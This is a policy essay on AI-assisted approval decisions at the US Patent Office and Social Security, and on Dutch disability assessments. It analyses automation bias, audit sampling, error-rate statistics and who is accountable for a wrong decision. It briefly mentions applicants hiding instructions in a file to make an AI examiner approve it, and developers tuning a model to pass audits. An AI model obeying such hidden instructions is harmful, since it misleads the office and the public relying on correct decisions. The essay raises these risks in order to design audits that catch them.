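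In October 2025 the US patent office began a pilot that sends AI search results to the applicant before an examiner starts work. According to IPWatchdog's *The USPTO's AI Agenda*, the applicant receives up to ten ranked documents and can then narrow the claims, postpone the examination or give up the application. The pilot had room for 3,200 applications, but by 16 April 2026 the office had received only 169 requests and granted 76, even though it had waived the $450 fee in March. Because demand was low, the office extended the deadline for requests to 1 June. One attorney complained that seven of the ten documents "missed the mark by miles" and that the other three were barely relevant, though this is only one applicant's experience.

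The office has been more cautious about generative AI, which could write the examiner's analysis. Snell & Wilmer's *Inside the USPTO's AI Rollout* (2026) reports that officials said in a webinar on 29 April 2026 that patent examiners could not use generative AI for official examination, though supervisors had been trying out a tool since the summer of 2025. They said the office planned small pilots over the next year in which AI would outline what the claims mean, summarise the invention, match claims to passages in earlier documents and analyse whether the law allows a patent on the subject. Examiners would remain the authors and final decision-makers, and would be able to trace every suggestion to a source.

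The officials promised not to expand the pilots without clear evidence of better quality. They proposed to measure the time saved, the clarity of first office actions, examiners' satisfaction, and changes in how often applicants respond to a final rejection or pay for further examination. But an examiner who granted every application on first reading could do well on all of these measures, so the office would also need to check whether the tool changed the grant rate and whether the extra grants or rejections were correct.

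By October 2026 the office's plans had grown to include AI agents. Schindler, the acting commissioner for patents, told Graham that agents could shorten the process "because you can pick up the phone and have conversations." If he meant conversations with applicants, another policy discourages them. Since October 2025, examiners have received credit for only one interview in each round of examination, and any further interviews need a supervisor's approval, according to JD Supra's *2025 USPTO Recap* (2025). The newest project, reported on 7 December in Wilkers's *Patent office seeks AI tools* (2026), would automate the publication of patents and does not affect the approval decision.

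Generative AI can influence examiners without writing any part of an official decision. MeriTalk reports that the office loaded its examination manual into Scout, its in-house AI tool, so that new examiners could ask about procedure without bothering their supervisors. Frakes and Wasserman's comparison of hiring years suggests that examiners keep the habits they learn early. If Scout's answers make rejection sound harder or easier to justify than the manual does, the new examiners who use it could all learn the same bias.

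The office has moved faster on trademarks. Its examining attorneys, who decide whether to register a brand name or logo, have had access to Scout since 1 July 2026, according to USPTO's *Head of the class*. Another tool has sorted 250,000 trademark applications into classes. Classification is easier to check than a patent search because a person can quickly see whether a logo for shoes is in the class for footwear, but can't easily tell whether a list of ten documents is missing an important one.

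### Social Security's decision-checking software

Social Security instead adopted software that checks what people have written. Glaze, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication*, trace this software to the electronic case files of the 1990s and 2000s. In the mid-2000s the agency gave state examiners an electronic questionnaire that led them through the disability rules step by step. It built a similar tool for the Appeals Council, based on a decision tree with about 2,000 possible types of decision.

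These tools also recorded why the Appeals Council and the federal courts had sent cases back. Staff used the records to map which mistakes were common in which hearing offices. They found that nearly all the errors were inadvertent and probably came from shortcuts that usually led to an acceptable result. This work helped the agency develop Insight, a program that checks draft decisions for about 30 kinds of quality problems.

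This kind of check can catch a judge who forgot to discuss a doctor's opinion. But it can't show whether the judge's threshold is right, since lenient and strict judges can both write defensible decisions. One-sided review may also skew the records, because federal courts see only refusals. Warnings based on their cases would therefore do more to fix weak refusals than to expose weak awards.

Glaze and colleagues are enthusiastic about the project, but their figures for it measure output. Appeals staff completed 94 cases each in fiscal year 2009 and 161 in 2017, an increase they link to performance standards, better case flow and faster training. The increase doesn't show whether the decisions became more accurate. Their account also stops in 2022, so it doesn't cover which tools the agency's judges use in 2026.

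### Three forms of delegation

**When AI searches and a person decides**, a missed document pushes the decision towards the default outcome, which is a grant for patents and a refusal for disability benefits. Leniency also depends on whether the official keeps searching after seeing the AI's results. Suppose an examiner working alone finds the decisive document for 60 percent of bad applications, and an AI tool finds it for 70 percent. If their misses are unrelated and she searches as well as using the tool, at least one of them will find it 88 percent of the time. If she relies on the tool's list, the rate is 70 percent, so the office gains 10 percentage points over the examiner working alone instead of 28.

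**AI drafts and a person signs.** The main question is whether the examiner forms a view before the AI drafts. USPTO webinar slides describe a tool that turns an examiner's own legal analysis and notes on earlier patents into a complete office action. This leaves the judgement with the examiner and makes rejections quicker to write, which removes one reason for granting doubtful applications. The planned tools that Snell & Wilmer describe would also choose which earlier documents to combine and draft the argument for obviousness, so the examiner would start from the model's analysis. *AI Use at the USPTO*, a note by the law firm OBWB, warns that a rejection drafted this way may look reasonable at first but misstate what the earlier document teaches.

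**AI decides and a person reviews the exceptions.** The rule for choosing exceptions can make decisions more or less lenient even if the reviewers are unbiased. Suppose a model approves 640 of 1,000 applications, 100 of them wrongly, and refuses 360, 60 of them wrongly. Officials review only the refusals and reverse half of the wrong ones and, by mistake, a tenth of the correct ones.

| | Model alone | After people review the refusals |
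|---|---|---|
| Approved | 640 | 700 |
| False accepts | 100 | 130 |
| False rejects | 60 | 30 |
| Total errors | 160 | 160 |

The review makes the system more lenient without making it more accurate. That may still be worthwhile if a wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong approval. This may be the case in health care, where Medicare's pilot requires a clinician to review every refusal. The office could instead have people review the cases in which the model is least confident, but then nobody would catch the mistakes the model makes with high confidence.

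### Dutch assessors who can overrule an algorithm

Disability insurance in the Netherlands shows what officials do when they can overrule part of a calculation. Garcia-Gomez, Koning and colleagues, in *Selective exercise of discretion in disability insurance awards*, studied all applications from January 2006 to July 2017. About 400,000 of them reached the stage at which the agency calculates a degree of disability:

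degree of disability = (1 − what the applicant could still earn / what the applicant earned before) × 100

An applicant needs at least 35 percent to get any benefit. The benefit rises at 45, 55 and 65 percent. At 80 percent, the applicant counts as fully disabled and receives 70 percent of previous earnings, up to a limit.

To work out what the applicant could still earn, a doctor first records the applicant's physical and mental limitations on a standard form. An occupational assessor enters these limitations, education and basic skills into an algorithm, which searches a database of real jobs. It lists the matches that imply the lowest degree of disability first, which roughly means the best-paid jobs. The assessor picks the first three that the applicant could actually do. The formula uses the middle wage of the three and the shortest working hours. If the assessor can't find three suitable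 jobs, the applicant counts as fully disabled.

The algorithm can't match jobs on mental capacity or social skills, so assessors have to judge these themselves. It might, for example, suggest a call-centre job for someone who can't cope with angry strangers. The assessor can rule that job out and use the next one on the list.

Ruling out a single job can decide whether an applicant gets a benefit. Suppose an applicant used to earn €15 an hour, and the algorithm finds four jobs with the same hours that pay €10.50, €10.00, €9.60 and €9.30. The middle wage of the three best-paid jobs is €10.00, so the degree of disability is 33 percent and the applicant gets no benefit. If the assessor rules out the best-paid job, the middle wage falls to €9.60, the degree of disability rises to 36 percent, and the applicant gets 28 percent of previous earnings.

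Applicants with low wages have to be much more impaired to qualify, because the formula measures disability as the share of earnings lost. If a cleaner on €11 an hour and an accountant on €30 can both now do only a €10 job, the cleaner is 9 percent disabled and the accountant 67 percent. This is deliberate, since the programme insures lost earnings.

Assessors seem to lean against it. Garcia-Gomez and colleagues compared each applicant's final degree of disability with what it would have been if the assessor had ruled nothing out. The table covers applicants whose final degree was 35 to 40 percent, just above the lowest threshold, divided into thirds by previous wage.

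| | Low wage | Middle wage | High wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor raised the degree by ruling out a job | 46.2% | 37.7% | 32.5% |
| Average rise, in percentage points | 3.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Would have got no benefit otherwise | 25.0% | 7.6% | 4.6% |

The table includes only people who finished above a threshold, so it could mislead if assessors also ruled out many jobs for high-wage applicants who stayed below it. The researchers therefore also looked at people whose unadjusted degree was just below a threshold, and again found that assessors raised the degree more for those on lower wages.

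Wages around the thresholds show the same pattern. Higher earners should have higher degrees of disability, yet applicants just above the 35 percent threshold had earned 7 percent less an hour than those just below it. They also had 14 percent more functional limitations. The wage drop was statistically significant at three of the five thresholds. At 66 other points on the scale, the researchers found only three significant jumps, about as many as chance would produce.

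### A correction that treats people unequally

Assessors are supposed to overrule the algorithm when it suggests a job the applicant can't do, so many of these interventions may correct its mistakes. In informal discussions, assessors told the researchers that suitable jobs are harder to find for low-wage applicants, who are less skilled and more impaired than higher-wage applicants with the same degree of disability. They considered it part of their job to look more closely at cases near a threshold, and thought this made the system fairer.

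The algorithm doesn't account for mental capacity, but that can't easily explain the whole pattern. Low-wage applicants are less likely than others to have a psychiatric diagnosis, so corrections for mental health alone should help them less often. The gap between wage groups also remained after the researchers adjusted for diagnosis, functional limitations, education and industry. Some assessors may be correcting the algorithm while others are softening a rule they find unfair, and Garcia-Gomez and colleagues can't separate the two motives.

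Softening the rule could help if poorer applicants need the money more. But it means officials change, case by case, the weight the law gives to previous earnings, and they don't all change it equally. About 60 percent of assessors raised the degree more often for low-wage applicants than for high-wage ones, while just under 35 percent did the reverse. About a quarter were more lenient than average with one of these groups and stricter than average with the other. This breaks the monotonicity assumption behind leniency designs, because no single ranking from strict to lenient fits both groups.

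The researchers then estimated what would happen if each applicant drew another assessor at random:

| Original result | Change with another assessor | Low wage | Middle wage | High wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No benefit | Gains a partial benefit | 0% | 2.3% | 13.0% |
| Partial benefit | Loses it | 7.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Full benefit | Drops to partial | 7.1% | 1.1% | 0% |

Low-wage applicants gain on average from the assessors' discretion, but their awards also depend more on which assessor they happen to get. For high-wage applicants, luck affects the refusals instead, since another assessor would have awarded benefits in some of those cases. The direction of these results is more believable than the exact figures. The zeros can't be exactly right if any applicant was within a fraction of a point of a threshold, and chance probably exaggerates the differences between assessors, because some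 handled as few as ten applicants in a wage group.

Two features of the Dutch system encourage leniency. Ruling out a job can raise the degree of disability but never lower it. Assessors can also see how each choice of jobs changes the benefit, so they know which exclusion will make an applicant eligible. An office could hide the benefit calculation until the assessor has ruled on every job. This would make it harder to choose exclusions to reach a desired result, but assessors would also spend time on exclusions that make no difference.

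An office that trained an AI examiner on the final Dutch awards would build the assessors' choices into the model. The model could learn that low-wage applicants tend to get a higher degree of disability than the formula gives them, without access to the interview notes that sometimes justified the increase. It would then apply the average adjustment to everyone, including people whose assessors had good reason to leave the list unchanged.

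### Whether overrides improve decisions

Changing refusals to approvals reduces harm only if the share of those applicants who qualify exceeds the approval threshold, *A*/(*A* + *R*), where *A* is the harm from a false accept and *R* is the harm from a false reject. If the two harms are equal, more than half of the overrides must be correct.

The Dutch records don't contain this share. The extra functional limitations among those just above the threshold are encouraging, because they suggest that assessors were helping people who were more impaired. But the Dutch formula doesn't base entitlement on impairment alone, and nobody independently determined whether these people were really unable to do the excluded jobs. The Texas figures from Medicare's pilot, where approvals rose after human review, have the same gap.

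An experiment could test whether AI recommendations help officials by giving them the same files with and without a recommendation. The Patent Office could use old applications for which challengers later found a decisive document, mixed with others that survived a thorough challenge. One group of examiners would work alone, and another would receive AI drafts, including some the researchers knew were wrong. Comparing the groups would show whether the drafts helped, and the second group's decisions on files with wrong drafts would show how often examiners noticed the errors. To reliably detect an improvement in accuracy from 80 to 84 percent, each group would need to decide about 1,400 files. At the usual 20 hours per file, that is about 14 years of one examiner's work for each group, which an office with thousands of examiners could spare.

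The examiners in such a test need normal deadlines, because an official with extra time may catch a bad draft that she would otherwise sign.

### What a signature adds

Signing a draft is usually quicker than overruling it, because the official who disagrees has to write her own reasons. The earlier formula for time pressure can include this if *t* now stands for the extra hours that overruling takes. With *h* again the cost of an hour, she approves an application that has probability *p* of qualifying when:

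- *p* > (*A* − *ht*)/(*A* + *R*), if the draft approves
- *p* > (*A* + *ht*)/(*A* + *R*), if the draft refuses

If either error does 10 units of harm and the delay from overruling a draft does 2, the thresholds are 40 and 60 percent. For every application between them, the official will follow the draft, whether it recommends approval or rejection. If pressure doubles the harm from each hour of delay, the range widens to between 30 and 70 percent. She will still overrule drafts that she thinks are clearly wrong, but the model's draft determines the outcome in borderline cases, where the choice of official used to matter most.

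This assumes that she has formed a view of her own, which also takes time. According to JD Supra, supervisors at the Patent Office must now review every office action, including those by experienced examiners. The office issues roughly 1.2 million actions a year, so a supervisor with 8 to 15 examiners has one to two hours for each, even if she does nothing else, which is less time than an examiner spends on the search alone.

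Suppose an official has 1,000 AI drafts, of which 100 are wrong, and an average of one hour to spend on each. A proper check takes five hours, so she can check 200 drafts and must sign the other 800 without checking them. If she picks the 200 at random and catches half of the wrong drafts among them, she corrects 10 and signs the other 90. If she instead checks 200 drafts that the model flagged as doubtful, and these include 60 of the wrong ones, she corrects 30. The flags won't help with an error that the model makes confidently in every similar case.

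An official's signature is more useful when the official knows something the model doesn't, as the Dutch assessors did after interviewing applicants. An hour talking to a claimant may therefore correct more mistakes than an hour rereading the file the model has already read. The office could also credit officials who overrule a draft with the time they would get for signing it, plus the extra hours that overruling takes, so that *ht* falls towards zero. Otherwise, its rule that a person makes the final decision will have the least effect on the busiest days.

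## Auditing approvals

When an official signs a draft without checking it, the decision looks the same as one she checked. To find out how many approvals are wrong, an office has to decide a sample of them again. Social Security did very little of this with its judges' decisions before 2010 and much more afterwards.

### The judge who approved nearly everyone

David Daugherty was an administrative law judge in Huntington, West Virginia. *Reforming the System of Review by Administrative Law Judges in Disability Insurance* (Warshawsky and Marchand, 2015) reports that he heard thousands of disability cases and ruled for the claimant in virtually all of them. It also reports that one law firm represented many of these claimants. The Wall Street Journal exposed him in an article in May 2011. According to Hoynes and colleagues' summary of the article, he bypassed the usual first-come, first-served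 queue and reviewed a disproportionate number of claims from one lawyer.

Both patterns should have stood out in the agency's own records. In 2007 the median judge allowed 65 percent of claims, and a judge at the 99th percentile allowed 96 percent. Even a judge who approves 90 percent of claims in the long run would approve 100 in a row only about once in 38,000 attempts. The lawyer's cases would have been just as easy to spot. If a lawyer brings 200 claims to an office with ten judges, rotation should put about 20 before each judge, and the chance of any given judge getting more than 35 is below one in a thousand.

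These patterns couldn't prove that any particular award was wrong, but they gave ample reason to read the files, and almost nobody was reading approvals. Jonas (2012), in *Statement of Judge Patricia Jonas*, told senators that the agency had done very little quality review of hearings because of tight budgets and the reaction of courts and Congress to a review programme in the 1980s. Judges got most of their written feedback when the Appeals Council sent a case back (a remand), and remands generally concerned refusals. A judge who refuses almost nobody gets almost no remands, so by that measure Daugherty's work would have looked faultless. Quick approvals also helped reduce the backlog at a time when more than 63,000 people had waited over 1,000 days for a hearing.

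According to Hoynes and colleagues, agency analysts had started to identify judges with extreme allowance rates before the newspaper article appeared. But the House Ways and Means Committee's *Report Confirms Social Security Judges Operate with Virtually No Oversight or Accountability* (2012) says members of Congress asked for an investigation after the article. The SSA Office of the Inspector General then found that the agency had started disciplinary action over a judge's workload performance only once in five years.

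### What Social Security changed

*A Government Success Story* (Ray and Lubbers, 2015) describes the reforms, which Gerald Ray helped run as an appeals judge. The agency's earlier audits had used small random samples, and reviewers checked only whether each outcome was appropriate. They wrote reports, but the quality of decisions barely changed. Most judges never learned what reviewers thought of their cases.

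The new reviewers instead recorded each mistake in the Appeals Council's electronic questionnaire. The agency sorted the mistakes into about 170 types and rebuilt its training around them. Judges practised applying the rules rather than listening to lectures about them. New judges took the course when they joined, and most existing judges took it in the summers of 2011 to 2013.

The agency introduced focused reviews for judges with unusual records. A board of senior officials chooses which judge to review, usually because of something odd in the data. A team of lawyers samples 60 or more cases, reads a smaller number in depth, agrees on its findings and presents them to managers. Hoynes and colleagues calculate that the average review covered 99 cases.

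In 2011 the agency also launched "How MI Doing?", a program that tells judges why the Appeals Council sent their cases back and how they compare with their office, region and the country. Judges can respond to such comparisons by moving towards the average, which makes them more alike without necessarily making them more accurate. Mashaw (1980), in *How Much of What Quality?*, considered an extreme version, a quota under which every judge would award benefits in, say, 30 to 40 percent of cases. He thought it would virtually eliminate the differences between judges, but would make claimants compete for benefits that the law promises to everyone who qualifies. Comparisons put much less pressure on judges than a quota would, but can push them in the same direction.

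Ray and Lubbers cite an inspector general's finding that the share of decisions with quality problems fell from 66 percent in fiscal year 2010 to 28 percent in 2013. The finding comes from *Administrative Law Judges with Both High Dispositions and High Allowance Rates* (2014), which the SSA Office of the Inspector General wrote in response to a request about judges who had closed at least 700 cases and allowed at least 85 percent of them in each of two years. The figures therefore probably describe unusually fast and lenient judges, whose records would tend to become less extreme anyway. Ray and Lubbers also say that courts were sending back a smaller share of refusals. In their table, that share fell from 50 percent in 2010 to 37 percent in 2013 but rose to 47 percent in 2014.

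### How much of the fall the reforms explain

Hoynes and colleagues tested the reforms on 4.1 million decisions from 2007 to 2015, a period in which the allowance rate fell by 22 percentage points. Judges took the new training at different times, while rotation gave them similar cases. The researchers could therefore compare trained judges with untrained ones in the same month, allowing for the hearing office, local unemployment and the claimants' characteristics. They then added one group of explanations at a time to see how much of the fall remained:

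| Explanations included so far | Fall still unexplained, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 22.0 |
| Office, unemployment, type of case and how it was assigned | 21.2 |
| The year the judge was hired | 17.6 |
| New training and focused reviews | 15.8 |
| The office's use of approvals without a hearing | 14.0 |

They conclude that the reforms explain 6.2 to 8.0 points of the 22-point fall, or 28 to 36 percent. This slightly overstates the effect because it includes the 0.8 points in the second row, which are unrelated to the reforms. Without them, the range is about 25 to 33 percent.

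New judges account for the largest part. Those hired in 2008 had allowance rates 3.4 points lower than judges already serving, and those hired in 2015 had rates 13.9 points lower. Judges hired from 2011 onwards started with the new training, so the study can't separate the training's effect from differences in the people hired. Hiring had resumed after a long disruption that began with a lawsuit over how to count veterans' preference, and it wasn't an audit reform.

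The training lowered the rates of longer-serving judges by 2.1 points. Judges who had a focused review had allowance rates 4.5 points lower, with a 95 percent range of roughly 0.6 to 8.4, and their office colleagues showed no detectable change. Only 3 percent of judges had been reviewed this way by 2015, so the reviews can explain only about 0.1 of the 22 points. Lasting differences between the reviewed judges and their colleagues could also bias the 4.5-point estimate in either direction, because the model doesn't compare each judge's rate before and after the review.

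The reforms may also have done more than the study could detect. "How MI Doing?" reached every office at once, so the study could not separate its effect from those of other events in 2011, including the newspaper story and a congressional hearing. Warshawsky and Marchand think the bad publicity may have made judges stricter. They also suspect that the recession brought in more weak claims, but Hoynes and colleagues found that unemployment and changes in the caseload explained little.

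### Whether fewer approvals meant better ones

Later earnings are partial evidence of whether a refusal was correct. An award to a borderline applicant lowered employment by 22 percentage points and annual earnings four years later by about $4,100. It also lowered the chance of earning more than the programme's limit for substantial work by 14 points. So of every 100 borderline applicants whom a stricter judge refused, about 14 later earned more than the limit because of the refusal. Most of those 14 refusals were probably correct, although some of these people may have been disabled at the time and recovered.

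The other 86 are harder to classify. Hoynes and colleagues estimate that about 43 percent of refused borderline applicants were employed, by adding the 22 points to the 21 percent average for all applicants. This estimate is rough because the average already includes refused applicants. Even so, most of these applicants weren't working, and the data can't show how many were unable to work and how many couldn't find a job.

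The earnings effect is 12 to 15 percent smaller than an earlier study found for the 1990s. Hoynes and colleagues think this is because the standard became stricter, so borderline applicants were less able to work than before. If they are right, with each further cut in the allowance rate, a larger share of the additional people refused would be unable to work.

Strict judges also became stricter. The allowance rate at the 5th percentile of judges fell from 36 to 22 percent, while the rate at the 95th fell from 89 to 68 percent. If the reforms had mainly corrected mistakes, the strictest judges should have approved more claims. The figures look more like a general rise in the threshold for approval. Hoynes and colleagues leave open whether the reforms also improved the judges' skill.

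The audits may have encouraged this. Ray and Lubbers say the random reviews dealt mainly with awards, and the agency hoped to add unappealed refusals. Checking awards corrected the old one-sided review, but a judge who wrongly refused a claimant without a lawyer could still expect no feedback on the mistake.

### Checking awards before payment begins

An audit can also stop wrong awards before they cost anything. Federal law requires Social Security to check at least half of the disability awards that state examiners make before it pays them. The Social Security Administration's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations* gives these results for fiscal year 2024:

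| | Awards | Share of those checked |
|---|---|---|
| Checked | 354,496 | 100% |
| Returned to the state office | 14,616 | 4.1% |
| Changed to refusals (projected) | 5,707 | 1.6% |
| Still refusals after all appeals (estimated) | 3,143 | 0.9% |

The agency expects the year's reviews to save $919 million in lifetime benefits, including health cover. The reviews cost $74 million, including appeals, so the expected saving is about $12 for each dollar spent. This total counts every stopped award as a gain, whether or not the claimant deserved it. It also can't be used to estimate what checking the other half would save, because the agency checked 72 percent of awards involving both of its disability programmes and 44 percent of those involving only disability insurance, and the first group had more errors.

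The Appeals Council runs a much smaller check on judges. In fiscal year 2011 its staff randomly selected 3,692 awards, less than 1 percent of the total. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Review of Administrative Law Judges' Decisions* (2012), the Council reviewed 813 of them, sent 550 back to the judges and, by January 2012, had reversed only 5. The error rate is 22 percent if every award the Council chose to review counts as an error, 15 percent if only those sent back count, and 0.1 percent if only those reversed outright count. The false-accept rate depends on how many of the 550 became refusals. If a third did, it was about 5 percent.

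The Council has 60 days to step in, and its rules forbid it to choose cases by judge or hearing office. The agency adopted this restriction in 1998, after a court criticised the 1980s programme for singling out judges with high allowance rates. Social Security can target a particular judge only in a focused review, which takes place after the 60 days and ordinarily can't change the award.

Mashaw had complained about late reviews in 1980, when the agency also waited until it was too late to correct wrong awards, to spare claimants a delay. But he defended the reviewers' practice of noting only fairly clear errors. In a close case, he argued, the claimant is either nearly disabled enough or only just disabled enough, so a mistake in either direction does little harm and is expensive to find.

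The ban on targeting exists to protect judges' independence. An AI examiner has no such independence, so an office could check the AI's most suspicious approvals before paying.

### What a sample can prove

Suppose an auditor reads *n* randomly chosen approvals and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians use the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent, which is close to 3/*n*, as the 95 percent upper limit on the error rate. If an audit of 300 approvals finds no errors, the error rate is probably below 1 percent, compared with about 3 percent for a focused review of 99.

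When the auditor finds errors, the estimated error rate has both a lower and an upper limit. Ten errors in 500 approvals give a rate of 2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 3.6 percent. For an office that grants 100,000 approvals a year, that is about 1,000 to 3,600 wrong approvals. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many files. For example, 40 errors in 2,000 approvals give an interval of about 1.4 to 2.7 percent. The number of approvals the office grants hardly affects the width, as long as the sample is a small part of them.

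Such samples reveal more about an office than about each person in it. The Appeals Council's 3,692 awards averaged between two and three per judge, too few to assess any one judge. Reviewing 300 awards by each of about 1,560 judges would mean reading about 470,000 files. An AI examiner that decides every case by the same rules needs only one sample of 300 for the same precision.

A random audit can still miss rare errors. If a model has a flaw that affects one approval in 1,000, a random sample of 500 approvals has a 61 percent chance of including no affected cases. An office would need to read about 3,000 approvals to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one.

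### When the auditor makes mistakes

All of this assumes that the auditor is always right. Suppose she catches a share *c* of the wrong approvals and mistakenly faults a share *f* of the correct ones. The error rate she reports will be:

reported rate = *cp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

The table shows what two auditors would report. The first catches most errors but raises some false alarms, and the second raises no false alarms but misses half the errors.

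| True error rate | Catches 80%, faults 2% of correct approvals | Catches 50%, faults none |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| 2% | 3.6% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 9.8% | 5.0% |

False alarms matter most when errors are rare, because an auditor then has many correct approvals to flag by mistake. If the first auditor reports ten errors in 500 approvals, the best estimate is that none of the approvals were wrong. If the second auditor reports the same ten, the best estimate is that 4 percent were wrong. Missed errors also weaken the evidence from a clean audit. If the auditor catches only half of the errors, the upper limit on the error rate after a clean audit of *n* approvals doubles from 3/*n* to 6/*n*.

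Social Security's checks on state awards may have this problem. The agency expects appeals to undo about 45 percent of the reviewers' reversals. Some of these appeals will succeed because the claimant has become sicker or found new evidence. But if they all succeeded because the reviewers were mistaken, the reviewers would have wrongly faulted only 0.7 percent of the good awards, and those mistakes would still make up nearly half of their reversals.

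Changes over time are also hard to interpret. For adults who claimed only Supplemental Security Income, a disability benefit for people on low incomes, the Social Security Administration projected that reviewers would change 1.6 percent of the awards they checked in fiscal year 2020. By 2024 the figure was 1.2 percent. The drop could mean that state examiners had become more accurate or that reviewers had become less critical.

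An office can estimate how many wrong approvals its auditors miss by having two of them read the same files separately. Suppose one finds ten wrong approvals and the other finds eight, and four are on both lists. The second auditor caught four of the first one's ten, or 40 percent, so her eight are probably about 40 percent of a total of 20. Together they found 14, which leaves about six that both missed. This works only if there are no false alarms and the auditors' misses are unrelated. If they tend to miss the same errors, the true total is higher than this estimate.

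### An audit for an AI examiner

Offices and researchers have tried most parts of such an audit separately, but no approval office appears to have published a complete audit of an AI examiner.

| Part of the audit | With human officials | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of approvals | Used by Social Security and the Patent Office | Proposal |
| Random sample of refusals | Used by the Patent Office and allowed at Social Security | Proposal |
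| Blind re-review | Recommended to the Patent Office in 2021 | Proposal, though researchers have compared simulated examiners with past rulings |
| Planted test cases | Proposal | Tried by researchers on AI judges, but not in a working office |
| Repetition after each update | No close equivalent | Proposal, though researchers have run the same cases through several models |

The office would start by drawing separate random samples of approvals and refusals. Auditing only approvals would reward a model for refusing everyone. The Social Security Administration already lets the Appeals Council sample unappealed decisions of both kinds. The office would also learn from the random samples what share of false accepts normally comes to light, which it needs to know before it can give detected ones extra weight.

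An auditor would then review each file without seeing the model's decision or reasons, because fluent reasons might lead her to check only whether they were defensible. She should receive approvals and refusals mixed together so that she can't guess the model's answer, and a third person could settle disagreements. Two people should also decide some of the files independently. If they disagree with each other on 15 percent of files and with the model on 17 percent, most of the disagreement comes from hard cases rather than the model.

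Planted cases test for errors that are too rare for a random sample to catch reliably. The Patent Office could take an invention from an old patent, describe it in new words and submit it as a new application, which the model should refuse. Social Security could take a strong claim and remove the one hospital record that supports it. But a model that gets all 60 planted cases of one kind right could still miss 5 percent of such cases, and planted cases only test for flaws that someone has thought of.

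The office would find some of those flaws by looking for patterns like the one in Daugherty's cases. A lawyer can't steer claims to a lenient judge if one model decides them all, but he can learn what the model approves. If one firm's applications succeed far more often than similar ones from other firms, the office should read a hundred of them. The firm may choose its clients well, or it may have found a weakness in the model.

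Every update requires a new audit, which could take a lot of work. To detect reliably that errors had risen from 2 to 3 percent, an office using separate random samples would need about 3,800 decisions from each version. At 20 hours per patent file, checking them all would take one examiner about 76 years. Running both versions on the same 10,000 files requires much less work. If they disagree on 200, people need to read only those, because on all the others both versions are right or both are wrong. Reading the 200 files would take one examiner two years. If the old version was right on 150 of them and the new one on 50, the update has added 100 errors in 10,000 decisions, or one percentage point.

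The audit has to use files that neither version saw in training, and the office has to replace them regularly, or developers may end up tuning the model to pass the audit. The office also needs a new random sample a few months after each release, because old files don't reflect how applicants have changed their applications to suit the new model.

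## Who answers for a wrong decision

If an audit shows that an office wrongly approves 2 percent of applications, someone has to fix the cause. Four parties contribute to an AI-assisted decision, and each controls something different.

| Party | What they control | What they can fairly answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Official who signs | How carefully she reads the file and the draft | Signing a bad draft that she had time to check |
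| Office | Quotas, the approval threshold, the choice of model | The overall rates of false accepts and false rejects |
| Supplier | The model's training, its updates and its documentation | Faults that proper testing would have found, and changes it didn't announce |
| Applicant | The facts in the application | False statements and hidden evidence |

An official can't fairly answer for errors she had no time to find, and blaming her would hide the office's decision about hours.

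To divide responsibility, an investigator needs to know what the model drafted and what the official changed. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* says that using an AI platform doesn't alone create a federal record. One factor is whether the agency relies on the material to make decisions. Even AI materials that are records may count as "intermediary", and agencies may destroy those once they have created the next record. If an office treated drafts this way, only the signed decision would remain, and the investigator couldn't tell whether the official had rewritten the draft or never read it.

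Since 19 October 2026, a contract clause from the General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for federal agencies, has placed new duties on suppliers of language models that handle US government data. The clause mainly protects that data. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley, suppliers must report a material violation within 72 hours and provide guidance when compliance depends on how the agency sets up the model. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that they must also make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. A supplier could meet these duties even if its model approved many bad applications, so an office that wants more protection has to write it into its own contract, for example by demanding notice of every update and continued access to the old version for comparison.

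Applicants are responsible for telling the truth. US patent applicants must disclose earlier documents they know of that bear on patentability, and courts can refuse to enforce a patent obtained by deliberate deception. Hiding instructions in a file to make a model approve it would also be deception. But an applicant who rewords a truthful description until the model accepts it has not misstated anything, so the office and the supplier should answer for the model's sensitivity to wording.

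### Independent judges and adjustable models

Social Security's judges work for the agency whose money they award, so federal law gives them qualified independence. The agency can train judges, tell them how to interpret its rules, expect a reasonable number of decisions and review their work. It can't press them towards a particular approval rate. The union in the Colvin case lost partly because it never claimed the agency meant the quota to raise awards.

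Applicants need protection from the office that controls an AI examiner, even though the examiner itself needs no protection from its employer. *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication* (Gelbach and Marcus, 2018) reports that the agency's judges decided 629,337 disability claims in 2013, or nearly 540 each. To lower their allowance rate by 5 percentage points, the agency would have had to influence more than a thousand judges, any of whom could have objected or sued. If a model made the decisions, one employee could raise the threshold for approval and cause about 31,000 more refusals a year, with no judges to object.

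The ban on pushing for an approval rate can't apply to a model in the same form, because whoever sets the threshold also largely determines how many applications pass. But the office can limit the reasons for choosing a threshold. It should depend on how sure the law requires an examiner to be, not on how much money is left or how long the queue is. Under Judge Plager's reading of patent law, the applicant wins when the evidence is evenly balanced, so a model that approved applications only when it was more than 65 percent sure would be stricter than the law.

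The office could publish the threshold and have a named senior official approve every change, after seeing how many past decisions it would have altered. The model's instructions need the same control, because changing them can also affect approvals. An inspector general should be able to read the log of changes without asking the people who made them.

### Patent fees that depend on approval

The Patent Office has a financial reason to be lenient. Applicants pay examination fees whether or not they succeed, but the office collects an issuance fee only when it grants a patent, and renewal fees only if the owner keeps the patent in force. According to The Hamilton Project's *Decreasing the Patent Office’s Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents* (2017), which summarises a proposal by Frakes and Wasserman, examining an application cost about $4,200 on average in fiscal year 2016. Large companies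 paid $1,600 of that, and smaller applicants paid less.

At the full fee, 100 applications would leave a gap of $260,000. To close it, an office that granted 70 of them would need about $3,700 in later fees from each patent, and an office that granted 50 would need $5,200.

Frakes and Wasserman's earlier research found signs that the office responds to this incentive. When short of money, it favoured technologies in which owners tend to renew their patents, and large applicants, who pay full fees. Backlogs give it another reason to approve, because refused applicants can file again. As the backlog grew, the office granted relatively more patents in technologies with many repeat applications. Examiners don't keep the fees, so any such pressure must reach them through guidance, training or production goals.

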